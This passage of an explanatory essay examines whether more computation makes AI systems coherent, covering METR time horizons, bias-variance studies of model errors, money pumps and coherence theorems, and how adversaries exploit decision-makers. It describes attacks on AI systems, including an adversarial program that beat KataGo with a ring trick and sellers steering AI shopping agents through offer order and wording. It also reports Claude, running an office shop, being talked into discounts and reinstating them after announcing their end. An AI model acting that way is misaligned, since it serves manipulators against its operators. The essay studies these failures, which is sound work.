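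Even the errors in the first and third rows may survive. If a model solves a problem in 20 percent of its attempts, training can reward the successful attempts and make them more common, but it has nothing to reward if the model never solves the problem. According to *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025), several studies have found that this kind of training mostly strengthens lines of reasoning the model already had. A copied habit could therefore persist if the model never tries an alternative.

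There is little direct evidence. OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning to solve reasoning problems, but it was still sensitive to unlikely text. McCoy and colleagues couldn't test the same model before that training, so we don't know how much the training helped. GPT-4's training included mathematics problems meant to improve its reasoning. In Itzhak and colleagues' tests, it scored 0.20 on the certainty effect, compared with 0.43 for the last GPT-3.5 model. But when they added a clearly inferior option to a choice between products, GPT-4's choices shifted towards the more expensive product by 0.38, while the older model's didn't shift at all. The two models differ in too many ways for us to attribute either difference to the mathematics problems.

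A better experiment would follow one model through its training. OLMo's developers publish its data and training methods, so researchers could save a copy after pretraining, after instruction tuning and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. They would then give each copy and a group of people the same new questions, in both orders. If the last stage removed the errors in decoding but left a human-like certainty effect, more training of that kind would probably not remove it.

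## How to compare growing budgets with growing tasks

Most of the experiments so far hold the task fixed and vary the computation. Outside experiments, the tasks change too. A company that gets a more capable model will give it bigger jobs, and the new model may be as short of computation on those jobs as the old one was on smaller ones. We can write the comparison as a ratio:

$$\text{budget-to-demand ratio} = \frac{C}{D(n)}$$

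Here $C$ is the computation a system can use on a task, and $D(n)$ is the computation it would need to do a task of $n$ steps well. If $C/D(n)$ is at least 1, the system can do the whole task well. If the ratio is below 1, the system has to take shortcuts, which can lead it to contradict itself.

How much a bigger budget helps depends on how quickly $D(n)$ grows. Suppose someone is checking a 100-page contract for spelling mistakes, and each page takes 10 units of work. A budget of 1,000 units is just enough, so the ratio of budget to required work is 1. Multiplying the budget by 1,000 raises the ratio to 1,000, and it falls back to 1 only if the contract grows to 100,000 pages.

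Suppose a festival organizer faces yes-or-no decisions that all affect one another, and has to compare every combination. Each extra decision doubles the work, so, as with the host's guest list, a thousand times the budget raises the limit only from 10 decisions to 20. If the festival grows from 10 decisions to 30, even the larger budget is about one thousandth of what the task requires. The organizer is then far more constrained than before, although the list of decisions is only three times as long.

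Real tasks fall between these cases. Even NP-hard problems can be manageable when their parts are mostly separate, and a good approximation may take much less work than the exact answer.

The ratio shows why more computation could remove a given inconsistency on a given task without making systems contradict themselves less in the work they actually do. Someone who only ever needs the 100-page contract checked gets the full benefit of a bigger budget, but someone who responds by sending longer contracts may get none of it.

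### How long AI tasks have become

The best-known measurements of task length come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task that the model is predicted to complete in half of its attempts. A task's length is the time a human expert would take to complete it, not the time the model takes. METR runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to task length.

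*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original study, reports that OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes and that the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR published new estimates in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is about 22 times o3's horizon, and doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year. If the work a task demands is proportional to its length, a user whose tasks grow at that pace needs ten times as much effective computation each year to keep the ratio of computation to work constant. Part of that increase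 can come from better algorithms, and part from more hardware.

These figures show that tasks of a fixed length are getting easier for AI. They can't show that failures are becoming rarer in use, because the definition of the horizon holds the failure rate constant. A model that always works at its 50 percent horizon fails half the time, whether the horizon is two minutes or two months. To know whether failures in use are becoming rarer, we also need to know which tasks people give the models. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that agents used by OpenAI's own researchers were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. So tasks there grew, but apparently more slowly than the models' ability to do them.

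The exact horizons are uncertain, partly because few people have done the long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. The November update adds much longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of their human times are also estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If the new estimates have the same weakness, a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

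Human time is also not the same as the computation an AI needs. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 added much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. We therefore can't measure how fast demand has grown simply by putting human hours into $D(n)$.

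### What the horizons leave out

METR's main task set consists of self-contained software, machine learning and cybersecurity jobs that a program can score. Everyday work is usually messier. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents inside OpenAI complete, without help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. That suggests a 50 percent horizon of a few hours on OpenAI's own tasks, compared with about a week on METR's. The same agents fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs trained models, so the horizon also varies a lot between kinds of work.

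Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at 80 percent success. The horizons estimated by extrapolating from METR's data are 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as that on Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google.

These 80 percent figures are sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam addresses. Suppose 15 percent of a company's requests lack necessary information or are impossible. A model would then have to complete 94 percent of the remaining requests to reach 80 percent overall. Its horizon could look very short even if it was good at every task that could be done. More computation wouldn't help with the impossible requests, so blaming those failures on a shortage of computation would make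 the ratio look worse than it is.

On some tasks it isn't clear what $D(n)$ would mean. METR asked models to design new evaluations and had its staff score them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it. So models are improving on these tasks too, but there are few such tasks and we don't know how much of the improvement came from more computation. Working longer won't necessarily help a model produce a good design if it can't tell a good one from a bad one.

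### What long runs cost

The budgets have grown too. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's heaviest users run up bills of up to $23,000 a day for coding agents. At GPT-6.2 Astra's public price, that would buy 575 million output tokens, or about 69,000 answers of the length that Guan and colleagues measured in smaller models. The real number of output tokens is probably lower, because agents also read a lot of text, which costs money too.

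We can't tell from this bill whether the agents had enough computation. A researcher may have spent the money on one enormous task or hundreds of small ones, and OpenAI's researchers often run several sessions at once. To find out, we would have to repeat the same task with different budgets and see whether the success rate changes.

### Whether smarter systems are a hotter mess

Sohl-Dickstein's claim that smarter systems are less coherent goes further than the argument about ratios, because it implies that a system could become less coherent as its abilities grow, not just stay as incoherent as before. He called this the hot mess theory of intelligence and tested it in 2023 by surveying 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people, and institutions. Five ranked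 the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. He didn't tell them his hypothesis.

Among living creatures, organizations and AI models alike, the more intelligent one group ranked an entity, the less coherent the other group tended to rank it. AI models ranked far less coherent than living creatures at the same level of intelligence.

The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, partly because the instructions combined several questions. They asked how well a single fixed utility function could explain an entity's behavior and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. A thermostat does well on both. A person with a job, three children and a choir does badly on the first, because nobody could easily write down one goal that explains everything they do, but they need not be undermining themselves. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges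 a related problem, that people may understand less of what a clever animal is doing. Crows might therefore look more erratic to us than sea anemones even if the two were equally coherent.

He also points out that a less coherent system can be more effective. For example, a system with 100 units of ability that uses 80 percent of it coherently puts 80 units towards its goals, while a system with 1,000 units that uses only 30 percent coherently puts 300 units towards its goals. The survey doesn't show whether greater ability outweighs lower coherence. It also compares different entities instead of giving one entity more computation, so it is better evidence of how the 11 scientists think about coherence than of how coherence changes.

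### Measuring the mess

Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, used measurements instead of opinions. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to most questions and calculated error-incoherence, the share of the error that comes from variance.

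Error-incoherence was higher on questions that the models reasoned about for longer. It also rose with the number of actions a model took when repairing software. On the science questions, the trend with reasoning length was nearly identical for every size of Qwen3, although the larger versions got more answers right.

Larger versions of Qwen3 had lower error-incoherence on easy general knowledge questions. On the hardest group, error-incoherence stayed flat or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. The larger models still made fewer errors on the hard questions. Their bias shrank at about the same rate as on easy questions, but their variance shrank more slowly, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

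Hägele and colleagues also built a small artificial case in which they knew the goal exactly. They trained transformers of different sizes to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the best value of something, in this case the lowest point of a long, narrow mathematical valley. Each transformer learned to predict the optimizer's next step from its current position, and then followed its own predictions. Larger transformers ended up closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of their error. This share, called error-incoherence, also rose as the run went on. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to keep up a long, coherent series of actions.

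This experiment provides little evidence about whether a powerful AI would pursue a wrong goal. The small transformers missed the lowest point because they optimized poorly, not because they had a different target, but the measure counts a consistent miss as bias in either case. The training may also have made the scatter worse. Each transformer learned from the positions that a good optimizer had visited, so it got little training in recovering from its own mistakes.

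### Whether longer reasoning causes the scatter

The paper's most robust finding is that longer reasoning goes with more varied errors, but this doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the variation. Models reason longer about harder questions, and they may also make more varied errors on those questions for reasons unrelated to the length of their reasoning.

Hägele and colleagues controlled for differences in difficulty between questions by comparing attempts at the same question. They split each model's attempts into those with more reasoning than its median for that question and those with less. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. Critics of the paper have suggested another explanation for this result, which is that a short argument may be able to reach only one or two plausible answers to a question, while a long one can reach several. Longer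 attempts would then be more scattered because of how the question is built, whichever model answered it. A model might also reason for longer because it is already unsure.

The better test is to change the amount of reasoning deliberately. When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. The effect was much smaller than the natural difference between long and short attempts, and in the opposite direction. The budget setting is imperfect because the developers of the commercial models don't publish how it works. Still, this test is the closest the paper comes to an experiment on thinking time, and it gives no reason to expect that more thinking on a fixed task makes errors more incoherent.

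### What the authors changed

Critics also objected to the word "incoherence", since a broken program that gives the same wrong answer to every question has an error-incoherence of zero. The original announcement made it easy to mistake variance's rising share of the error for a sign that models were getting worse, when their total error was falling.

Hägele and colleagues accepted part of this criticism and revised their blog post. They now refer to "error incoherence", say that they care about what errors look like and not how often they occur, and describe the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence as inconsistent. One of them defended the rest in a reply to the critics. He argued that AI companies work hard to reduce total error but put no comparable pressure on how the remaining error divides into bias and variance, so we need to measure the split.

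That is a fair reason to measure it, but the paper also argues from theory that we shouldn't expect coherent goal pursuit without considerable effort. Models are dynamical systems, in which each state leads to the next by some rule, and almost none of the possible dynamical systems act as optimizers. Critics replied that almost none of them write grammatical English either, yet language models do. The author answered that every desirable property takes work. But developers are doing that work by training models to complete long tasks, and METR's figures suggest that it is succeeding.

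In the Qwen3 results, the variance itself fell on hard questions as models grew, but slowly. So the paper supports a modest version of the argument about ratios. A bigger model's answers to the same question vary less, but someone who keeps moving on to harder questions may see little improvement. The paper doesn't support the stronger claim that getting smarter makes a system less coherent on a given task.

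### Pooling several answers

If errors are scattered, we can average them out. Hägele and colleagues took 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers in the group, and bias stayed the same. Suppose a model has a squared bias of 0.05 and a variance of 0.15. Averaging 32 answers cuts the variance to about 0.005, so the total error falls from 0.20 to 0.055 and error-incoherence falls from 75 to 9 percent. Averaging more answers would barely reduce the error further, because nearly all of what remains is bias.

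METR's data give a rough idea of how many failures repeated attempts could fix. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed in all six on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been an independent coin flip, only about 3 percent of tasks would have had six identical results. Much of the difference between success and failure was therefore stable across attempts, and trying again would not have helped with the third that GPT-5 always failed, unless successes were very rare and METR missed them.

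For the mixed tasks, the result depends on whether anyone can recognize a success. Suppose a model gets a task right in 40 percent of its attempts. If it makes five attempts and we accept the majority answer, its answers become more consistent, but the chance of a correct one drops to 32 percent. If a program can check each attempt and we keep any that passes, the chance rises to 92 percent. Pooling attempts is therefore much more useful for software with good tests than for choosing a research direction, which no program can check.

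Pooling also requires that the agent can repeat a task from the same starting point. An agent can write a function 32 times and combine the results, but it can't do that with emails it has already sent to a customer. Hägele and colleagues make this point about actions in the world, which often can't be undone.

### Cutting a long task into short ones

An agent can also check its work during a task. Suppose it makes an uncorrected mistake in 1 percent of its steps, and one such mistake ruins the work. It has an even chance of completing 69 steps. If it checks every step and catches 90 percent of these mistakes, it has an even chance of completing 693. The checks may double the work per step, but the agent can handle tasks ten times as long. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt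 to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. This fits the example and contradicts the idea that scatter must build up over a long run. But if a misconception caused the mistake, an agent that still holds it will miss the mistake when checking.

Splitting a task helps most when the work would otherwise double with every step. Suppose the festival organizer now faces 40 decisions. Comparing every combination takes about a trillion units of work. The organizer could instead divide the decisions into equal groups, work out each group separately, and use 100 units to make each pair of groups fit together.

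| Number of groups | Work within groups | Work to fit groups together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1.1 trillion | 0 | about 1.1 trillion |
| 2 | 2,097,152 | 100 | 2,097,252 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 600 | 4,696 |
| 5 | 1,280 | 1,000 | 2,280 |
| 8 | 256 | 2,800 | 3,056 |
| 20 | 80 | 19,000 | 19,080 |

Dividing the task into five groups cuts the work by a factor of almost 500 million. With more groups, the organizer spends most of the effort on making their plans agree. If 100 units isn't enough for that, the stage and the sound system may each be well planned but not fit together. Dividing the task therefore adds a source of incoherence that a single planner with enough computation wouldn't have. A shared record of earlier decisions makes it easier to fit the plans together, provided each agent reads it.

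METR deliberately leaves out tasks that are easy to split. It counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. METR's time horizons may therefore underestimate what AI can do on projects that are easier to split. Cotra describes agents that completed projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a web browser or a C compiler, or converting a huge game to run on another system. The results weren't perfect, but they were better than the agents' measured horizons suggested. All of these projects had clear specifications, and a compiler also has separate parts and can be tested on many existing programs.

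Cotra also reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four of them reliably. Repeated attempts and a good check could help with the ten it solved only sometimes. There is less evidence for teams of agents on work that is hard to check. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that rules for making decisions might let an organization act more coherently than its members, and that developers should therefore work on getting many models to cooperate. But his raters judged more intelligent organizations to be less coherent.

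People still do much of the work of dividing projects into tasks and combining the results. OpenAI says that its agents, under human direction, can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. If two agents return contradictory results, a researcher may notice and have one of them redo its work. The project's success then depends partly on human thinking that isn't counted in the agents' token budget.

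## When exploitation by others forces coherence

A seller who notices that a customer's choices contradict each other may try to profit from the contradiction. The risk of being exploited in this way gives people and machines a reason to become coherent, whether or not they have more computation.

### Money pumps and Dutch books

Suppose the flat-hunter, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, has rented flat A. A letting agent who knows these preferences charges €1 for each swap. The flat-hunter pays to exchange A for C, then C for B, then B for A. The flat-hunter preferred each new flat to the one before, but is now back in flat A and €3 poorer. This cycle is called a money pump, and the agent can repeat it.

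*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes a money pump for people who prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but switch if a coin flip first decides whether they get to play. The same method works on the raffle example, where the choice is between a certain €30 and an 80 percent chance of €40. The prize starts as the €30, and before the draw the person pays a cent to change it to the chance of €40. If they win the raffle, they now prefer the certain €30 and pay another cent to change it back. Leaving the prize alone would have saved them one cent if they lost the raffle and two cents if they won.

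A Dutch book exploits inconsistent probabilities in the same way. Someone who thinks a coin has a 60 percent chance of heads and a 70 percent chance of tails should be willing to pay 60 cents for a bet that pays €1 on heads and 70 cents for one that pays €1 on tails. If they buy both, they spend €1.30 and collect €1 however the coin lands.

A bookmaker can also exploit less obvious contradictions. Suppose someone gives rain a 60 percent chance, strong wind a 70 percent chance if it rains, and both together only 20 percent, although the first two numbers imply 42 percent. The bookmaker can sell them two bets, one for 60 cents that pays €1 if it rains, and one for 70 cents that pays €1 if it rains with strong wind and is refunded if it stays dry. The bookmaker also buys a bet from them for 20 cents that pays €1 if both happen. The bookmaker then makes 40 cents if it stays dry and 10 cents if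 it rains, with or without strong wind.

These arguments assume that a rational agent takes whichever bet has the highest expected utility by its own estimate, a premise Pacuit lists in *Rationality (Lecture 6)*. Real people can decline such a bet, perhaps because they reasonably suspect that anyone so eager to bet with them knows something they don't.

### From sure losses to coherent machines

The argument that advanced AI will be coherent starts from these losses. A strategy is dominated if another one would leave the agent better off in some way it cares about and worse off in none. According to the argument, theorems show that any agent that can't be described as maximizing expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies. Sufficiently advanced agents won't do that, so they will be coherent. Omohundro gave the example of someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose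 to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and who will therefore waste a lot of time taking taxis between them.

Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve. He suggests that a powerful machine might still look coherent to us because we couldn't tell when it was going in circles. This is a weaker and more plausible claim than saying the machine would be perfectly coherent. If nobody else can find a flaw, the machine will lose nothing from it in trades with others, though the flaw may still waste the machine's own time.

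Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that the theorems in the first step don't exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects expected utility to the axioms and doesn't involve losses. The Dutch book theorem involves losses but constrains only beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem shows that undominated policies maximize some expected utility, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. That leaves money pumps, which depend on assumptions about how the agent trades.

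One such assumption is that the agent looks no further than the next swap. Suppose the flat-hunter knows all three offers in advance, and refusing one ends the series. They would swap B for A at the third offer, so accepting B at the second means ending up with A. The flat-hunter prefers C to A and therefore stops at C, having paid €1 for a flat they like better. Their preferences are still circular, but the money pump has failed. In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money pumps for all four axioms, aimed at agents who know every trade in advance, but his pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness.

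Thornley challenges the argument for completeness. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If the extra dollar changes nothing, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and their preferences are incomplete. A trader could offer them the album for the egg, and then the egg minus a dollar for the album. They might accept both trades and lose a dollar for certain. But they can avoid this by never choosing anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. After trading away the egg, they would refuse the egg minus a dollar. Thornley proves that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided the agent knows its future trades, can plan ahead and has transitive strict preferences.

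This reply defeats the claim that exploitation forces every advanced agent to maximize expected utility. It helps less with the language models people use now, because the policy needs a record of past refusals. Two copies of a model in separate conversations don't share one, so a trader could get the egg from the first copy and sell it back, minus a dollar, through the second. The reply also covers only gaps in preference. Someone who strictly prefers each flat to the next in a circle still has to rely on foresight or on refusing to trade.

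Even a fully coherent agent might not pursue far-reaching goals. Shah points out in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that any behavior maximizes some utility function. AI Impacts explains in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* that the function only has to rate the agent's actual history above every other history. A flat-hunter who pays to go round in circles forever would be coherent if they wanted to keep moving. The €3 counts as a loss only because we assume they care about flats and money.

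Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with Shah's conclusion. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that his logic is sound but argues that it misses a connection between coherence and goals. The most convincing connection comes from training. If developers reward an agent for how much money it has at the end of a task, training will discourage it from paying to end up back where it started. But then the agent pursues an outcome because of the reward the developers chose, and the coherence theorems add little to the explanation.

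### When a repair is worth its cost

A resource-rational agent would repair an inconsistency only if exploiters would otherwise take more than the repair costs. Suppose the agent expects to make $n$ decisions of some kind. Others exploit the flaw in a share $q$ of them, and take $\ell$ each time. The repair has a one-off cost $K$ and adds $k$ to the cost of every decision. Repairing is worthwhile if

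$$n\,q\,\ell > K + n\,k$$

Suppose a company's AI agent places 10,000 orders a month and favors whichever offer it reads first. If sellers use this to overcharge by €2 on 20 percent of orders, the company loses €4,000 a month. Having the agent compare the offers again in reverse order costs 10 cents per order, or €1,000 a month, plus €500 to set up, so the repair pays for itself within the first month. If sellers exploited only 2 percent of orders, the loss would be €400 a month, and the company would lose less by leaving the flaw alone.

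The flat-hunter should probably leave their inconsistent preferences alone too. They move every few years, and the chance that a letting agent will ever offer them that series of swaps may be one in a thousand, so the expected loss is 0.3 cents. Working out a consistent trade-off between rent and space might take ten minutes of their time, worth €5 at 50 cents a minute. Doing so could still help them choose a better flat, but the risk of exploitation gives them almost no reason to do it. A much quicker defense is to stop swapping as soon as they are offered a flat they have already left.

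The difficulty with this rule is that $q$ depends on what exploiters expect to gain. If finding the company's flaw costs a seller €1,000 and using it brings in €4,000 a month, somebody will look for it, so a flaw isn't safe just because nobody has exploited it yet. Cheaper computation lowers the cost of both repairing flaws and searching for them. If the cost of searching falls faster, an agent could lose more to exploiters than before.

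### Worst cases that someone chooses

An adversary also changes which errors matter. If a method loses $\ell(x)$ on case $x$, and case $x$ comes up with probability $p(x)$, then

$$\text{ordinary loss} = \sum_x p(x)\,\ell(x), \qquad \text{adversarial loss} = \max_x \ell(x)$$

Lieder and Griffiths's equation ranks methods by their average performance, which corresponds to the first formula. Suppose a method fails in one case in 1,000 and loses €100 each time. Its ordinary loss is 10 cents per case, but someone who can pick the case takes €100 every time. If more thinking made failures ten times rarer, the ordinary loss would fall to one cent, but the adversarial loss would stay at €100 until failures became too hard to find.

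Even a good heuristic can be easy to exploit. One example is the 16-cent rule, which is to take the first bet that pays at least 16 cents on the most probable color. Someone who knows that a person uses this rule could make the first bet one that pays 16 cents on that color and nothing on the others. If the color has a 70 percent chance, the bet is worth 11.2 cents. The next bet could pay 25 cents on every color, and the person would never look at it.

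Go programs are the best-studied case in AI. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, a free Go program much stronger than any human. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, even though amateurs could beat the adversary. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones, which KataGo treated as safe until the adversary was about to capture it. KataGo lost most games even when it searched ten million positions per move. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the trick and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a similar program.

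KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions from the attack. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defense and two others, using a different type of neural network and repeatedly training against new adversaries. Some of the defenses stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with new versions of the ring. Go favors defenders because its rules are fixed and a program can practice against itself without limit. Even so, extra search and extra training only made the flaw harder to exploit and did not remove it.

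### Training a program to steer people

People also have exploitable habits. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a program to find them automatically. They trained a neural network to predict the choices of 484 people who had played a simple game under normal conditions. They then trained an adversary against that network, because training it on real people would have taken far too long, and tested it on 157 new people.

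In the game, people repeatedly chose between a square on the left and one on the right, and some choices earned a cent. The adversary tried to make them prefer one side, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each side, so it couldn't make the target pay more often. People nevertheless chose the target 70 percent of the time. In simulations, the adversary first rewarded the target until the player settled on it. It then assigned the other side's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose that side, so the player never saw them.

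A second adversary controlled only the order of symbols in a task. People had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. They made 9.5 errors on average when the order was random and 11.7 when the adversary chose it. The difference is small, but this adversary got no information about how the person was doing.

In a third game of ten rounds, people received 20 units per round and could pass some to a partner. The experimenters tripled whatever they passed on, and the partner chose how much to return. When the partner was an adversary trained to maximize its own profit, it returned a lot at first to build trust, then less and less, and nothing in the last round. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary to make the two players' earnings equal, and it narrowed the gap, so the same technique can serve cooperative ends.

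The people in the first game were not obviously making a mistake, because choosing the side that has paid more is sensible if the payments don't depend on what you are about to do. The adversary made that assumption false, much as the mechanic's move to a new garage made the old fault rate wrong. Thinking longer about each choice would have helped only people who began to suspect what was going on.

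An attack also works best on the kind of decision-maker it was trained for. The adversary trained for people got a standard learning algorithm to choose the target only 55 percent of the time, and an adversary trained for the algorithm got the network that imitated people to choose it 58 percent of the time. This gives some protection to a person with unusual habits, but less to a language model, because anyone who can use the model can practice on it in private, and an attack that works on one copy will usually work on the others.

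### Markets that teach and markets that protect

Traders who keep losing money have a reason to change. At a sports card show, John List (2003) gave people one of two collectibles of similar value at random and let them swap it for the other, so about half should have swapped. Only about 23 percent of ordinary visitors did, as if owning an object made it more valuable to them, compared with 45 percent of professional dealers. Visitors who traded often behaved much like dealers. Experience may have weakened their attachment to what they owned, or people who get too attached to their cards may never become dealers. In *The Market*, List and Millimet ran field experiments with more than 800 people and found evidence that market experience does make preferences more consistent.

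Competition, however, can protect inconsistent people without changing them. *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) describes someone who has 3 units to spend today, 2 tomorrow and 1 the day after. On any day, this person gives each later day half the weight of the present one, but they wrongly believe that tomorrow they will weight the last two days equally.

| | Today | Tomorrow | Day after |
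|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| After the first trade with a monopolist | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| After the second trade with a monopolist | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 |
| After both trades in a competitive market | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The monopolist first sells the person a more even split of spending over the last two days. The next day, the person wants to spend more at once, and the monopolist sells them an uneven split again. They end up with less on all three days. If several traders compete, prices improve until the person gets back exactly what they started with. In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) proved that competition rules out such losses for a wide range of inconsistent consumers, provided that the value of spending on one day doesn't depend on spending on the others. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) add that such losses become plausible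 when trading is costly, but only for people who misjudge their own future behavior.

The consumer in the competitive market is as inconsistent as the one who dealt with the monopolist, but the inconsistency now costs them no money, so they have no pressure to correct it. This undermines the idea that exploitation will eventually make every trader coherent, since the pressure depends on how much market power the exploiters have.

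Competition doesn't prevent every kind of harm, either. If the same person starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units, free trade at competitive prices again leaves them with 3, 2 and 1. The total is still 6, so nobody has taken anything from them, but the result is worse by their own standards on each of the three days.

Competing firms can also profit from costs that customers overlook. Laibson found a printer for $29.99 that would use about $2,400 of ink over four years at the recommended rate. In a 2003 survey, only 3 percent of buyers said they had known the price of ink per page when they bought their printer. In 80 eBay auctions run by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, items with free shipping brought in $7.54 on average, and items with a $3.99 shipping charge brought in $10.14 including shipping.

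A competitor may gain nothing by warning these customers. Suppose a bank account costs €100 a year to provide, and 60 percent of customers run up €90 each in fees they didn't expect. The fees bring in an average of €54 per customer, so competition pushes the price of the account down to €46. An honest bank with no hidden fees has to charge €100. If it explains the fees to its rival's customers, they will stay with the rival, pay €46 and take care to avoid the fees. Laibson calls this the curse of education.

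An AI shopping agent could end this arrangement, since adding up the price of a printer and its ink takes almost no computation. More computation would remove the error here, provided the agent knows to look for the other costs.

### AI agents that buy and negotiate

Sellers may instead find other weaknesses in AI agents. In 2025, Microsoft researchers built Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which some AI agents bought for customers and others sold for businesses. All the models strongly favored the first offer they received. The researchers estimated that this made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as better quality. Amine Allouah and colleagues (2025) had AI agents shop in a mock online store and shuffled the products' positions. Position affected what the agents bought, though the effect differed between models, and small changes to a product's description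 could substantially raise its sales.

Experimenters measure these same order and wording effects in questionnaires, but here someone profits from them. More thinking may help with some of them. In the simulated price negotiations described earlier, reasoning models lost less than other models to sellers who opened with an anchor.

In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude a small office shop to run, and employees soon talked it into discounts. When one of them pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because nearly all the customers were staff, Claude agreed and announced it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. Later that year, Anthropic switched to newer models and made the shopkeeper check costs before quoting a price. The shop mostly stopped losing money, though employees could still talk it into some bad deals. Because the model and the procedure changed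 together, we can't say how much each contributed.

None of these experiments is a true money pump, in which a buyer pays for a series of trades and ends up with what they started with. Wang and colleagues warn that unstable preferences could expose AI systems to Dutch books, but they didn't try to exploit the preference cycles they measured, which were rarer in more capable models. Sellers have easier methods, such as getting a high price for one ordinary purchase by being first on the list.

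Greater ability could even make models exploitable in new ways. Wang and colleagues found that many models tend to pick the shorter version of a tedious task, and that this tendency was stronger in the more capable ones. If it extends to reading, a seller could hide a charge in a long, dull contract. But choosing a shorter task is different from skimming a contract, so someone would have to test this.

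### Whether a repair carries over

After losing money to one trick, an agent can fix the general inconsistency or only learn to avoid that trick. Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren tested this with preference reversals. In a typical reversal, someone prefers a likely small prize to an unlikely large one, but values the first bet at €4 and the second at €6. A trader can sell them the second bet for €6, swap it for the first, and buy the first back for €4, leaving them €2 poorer.

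Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, subjected people to market-like discipline of this kind, and they stopped reversing their preferences. The improvement carried over to choices outside the market, including hypothetical ones and ones about the environment, which is good evidence that a correction learned in one setting can extend to others. But people became consistent by lowering their stated prices, and they may have learned only to quote less for long shots. That habit would remove this reversal without making their other choices more coherent.

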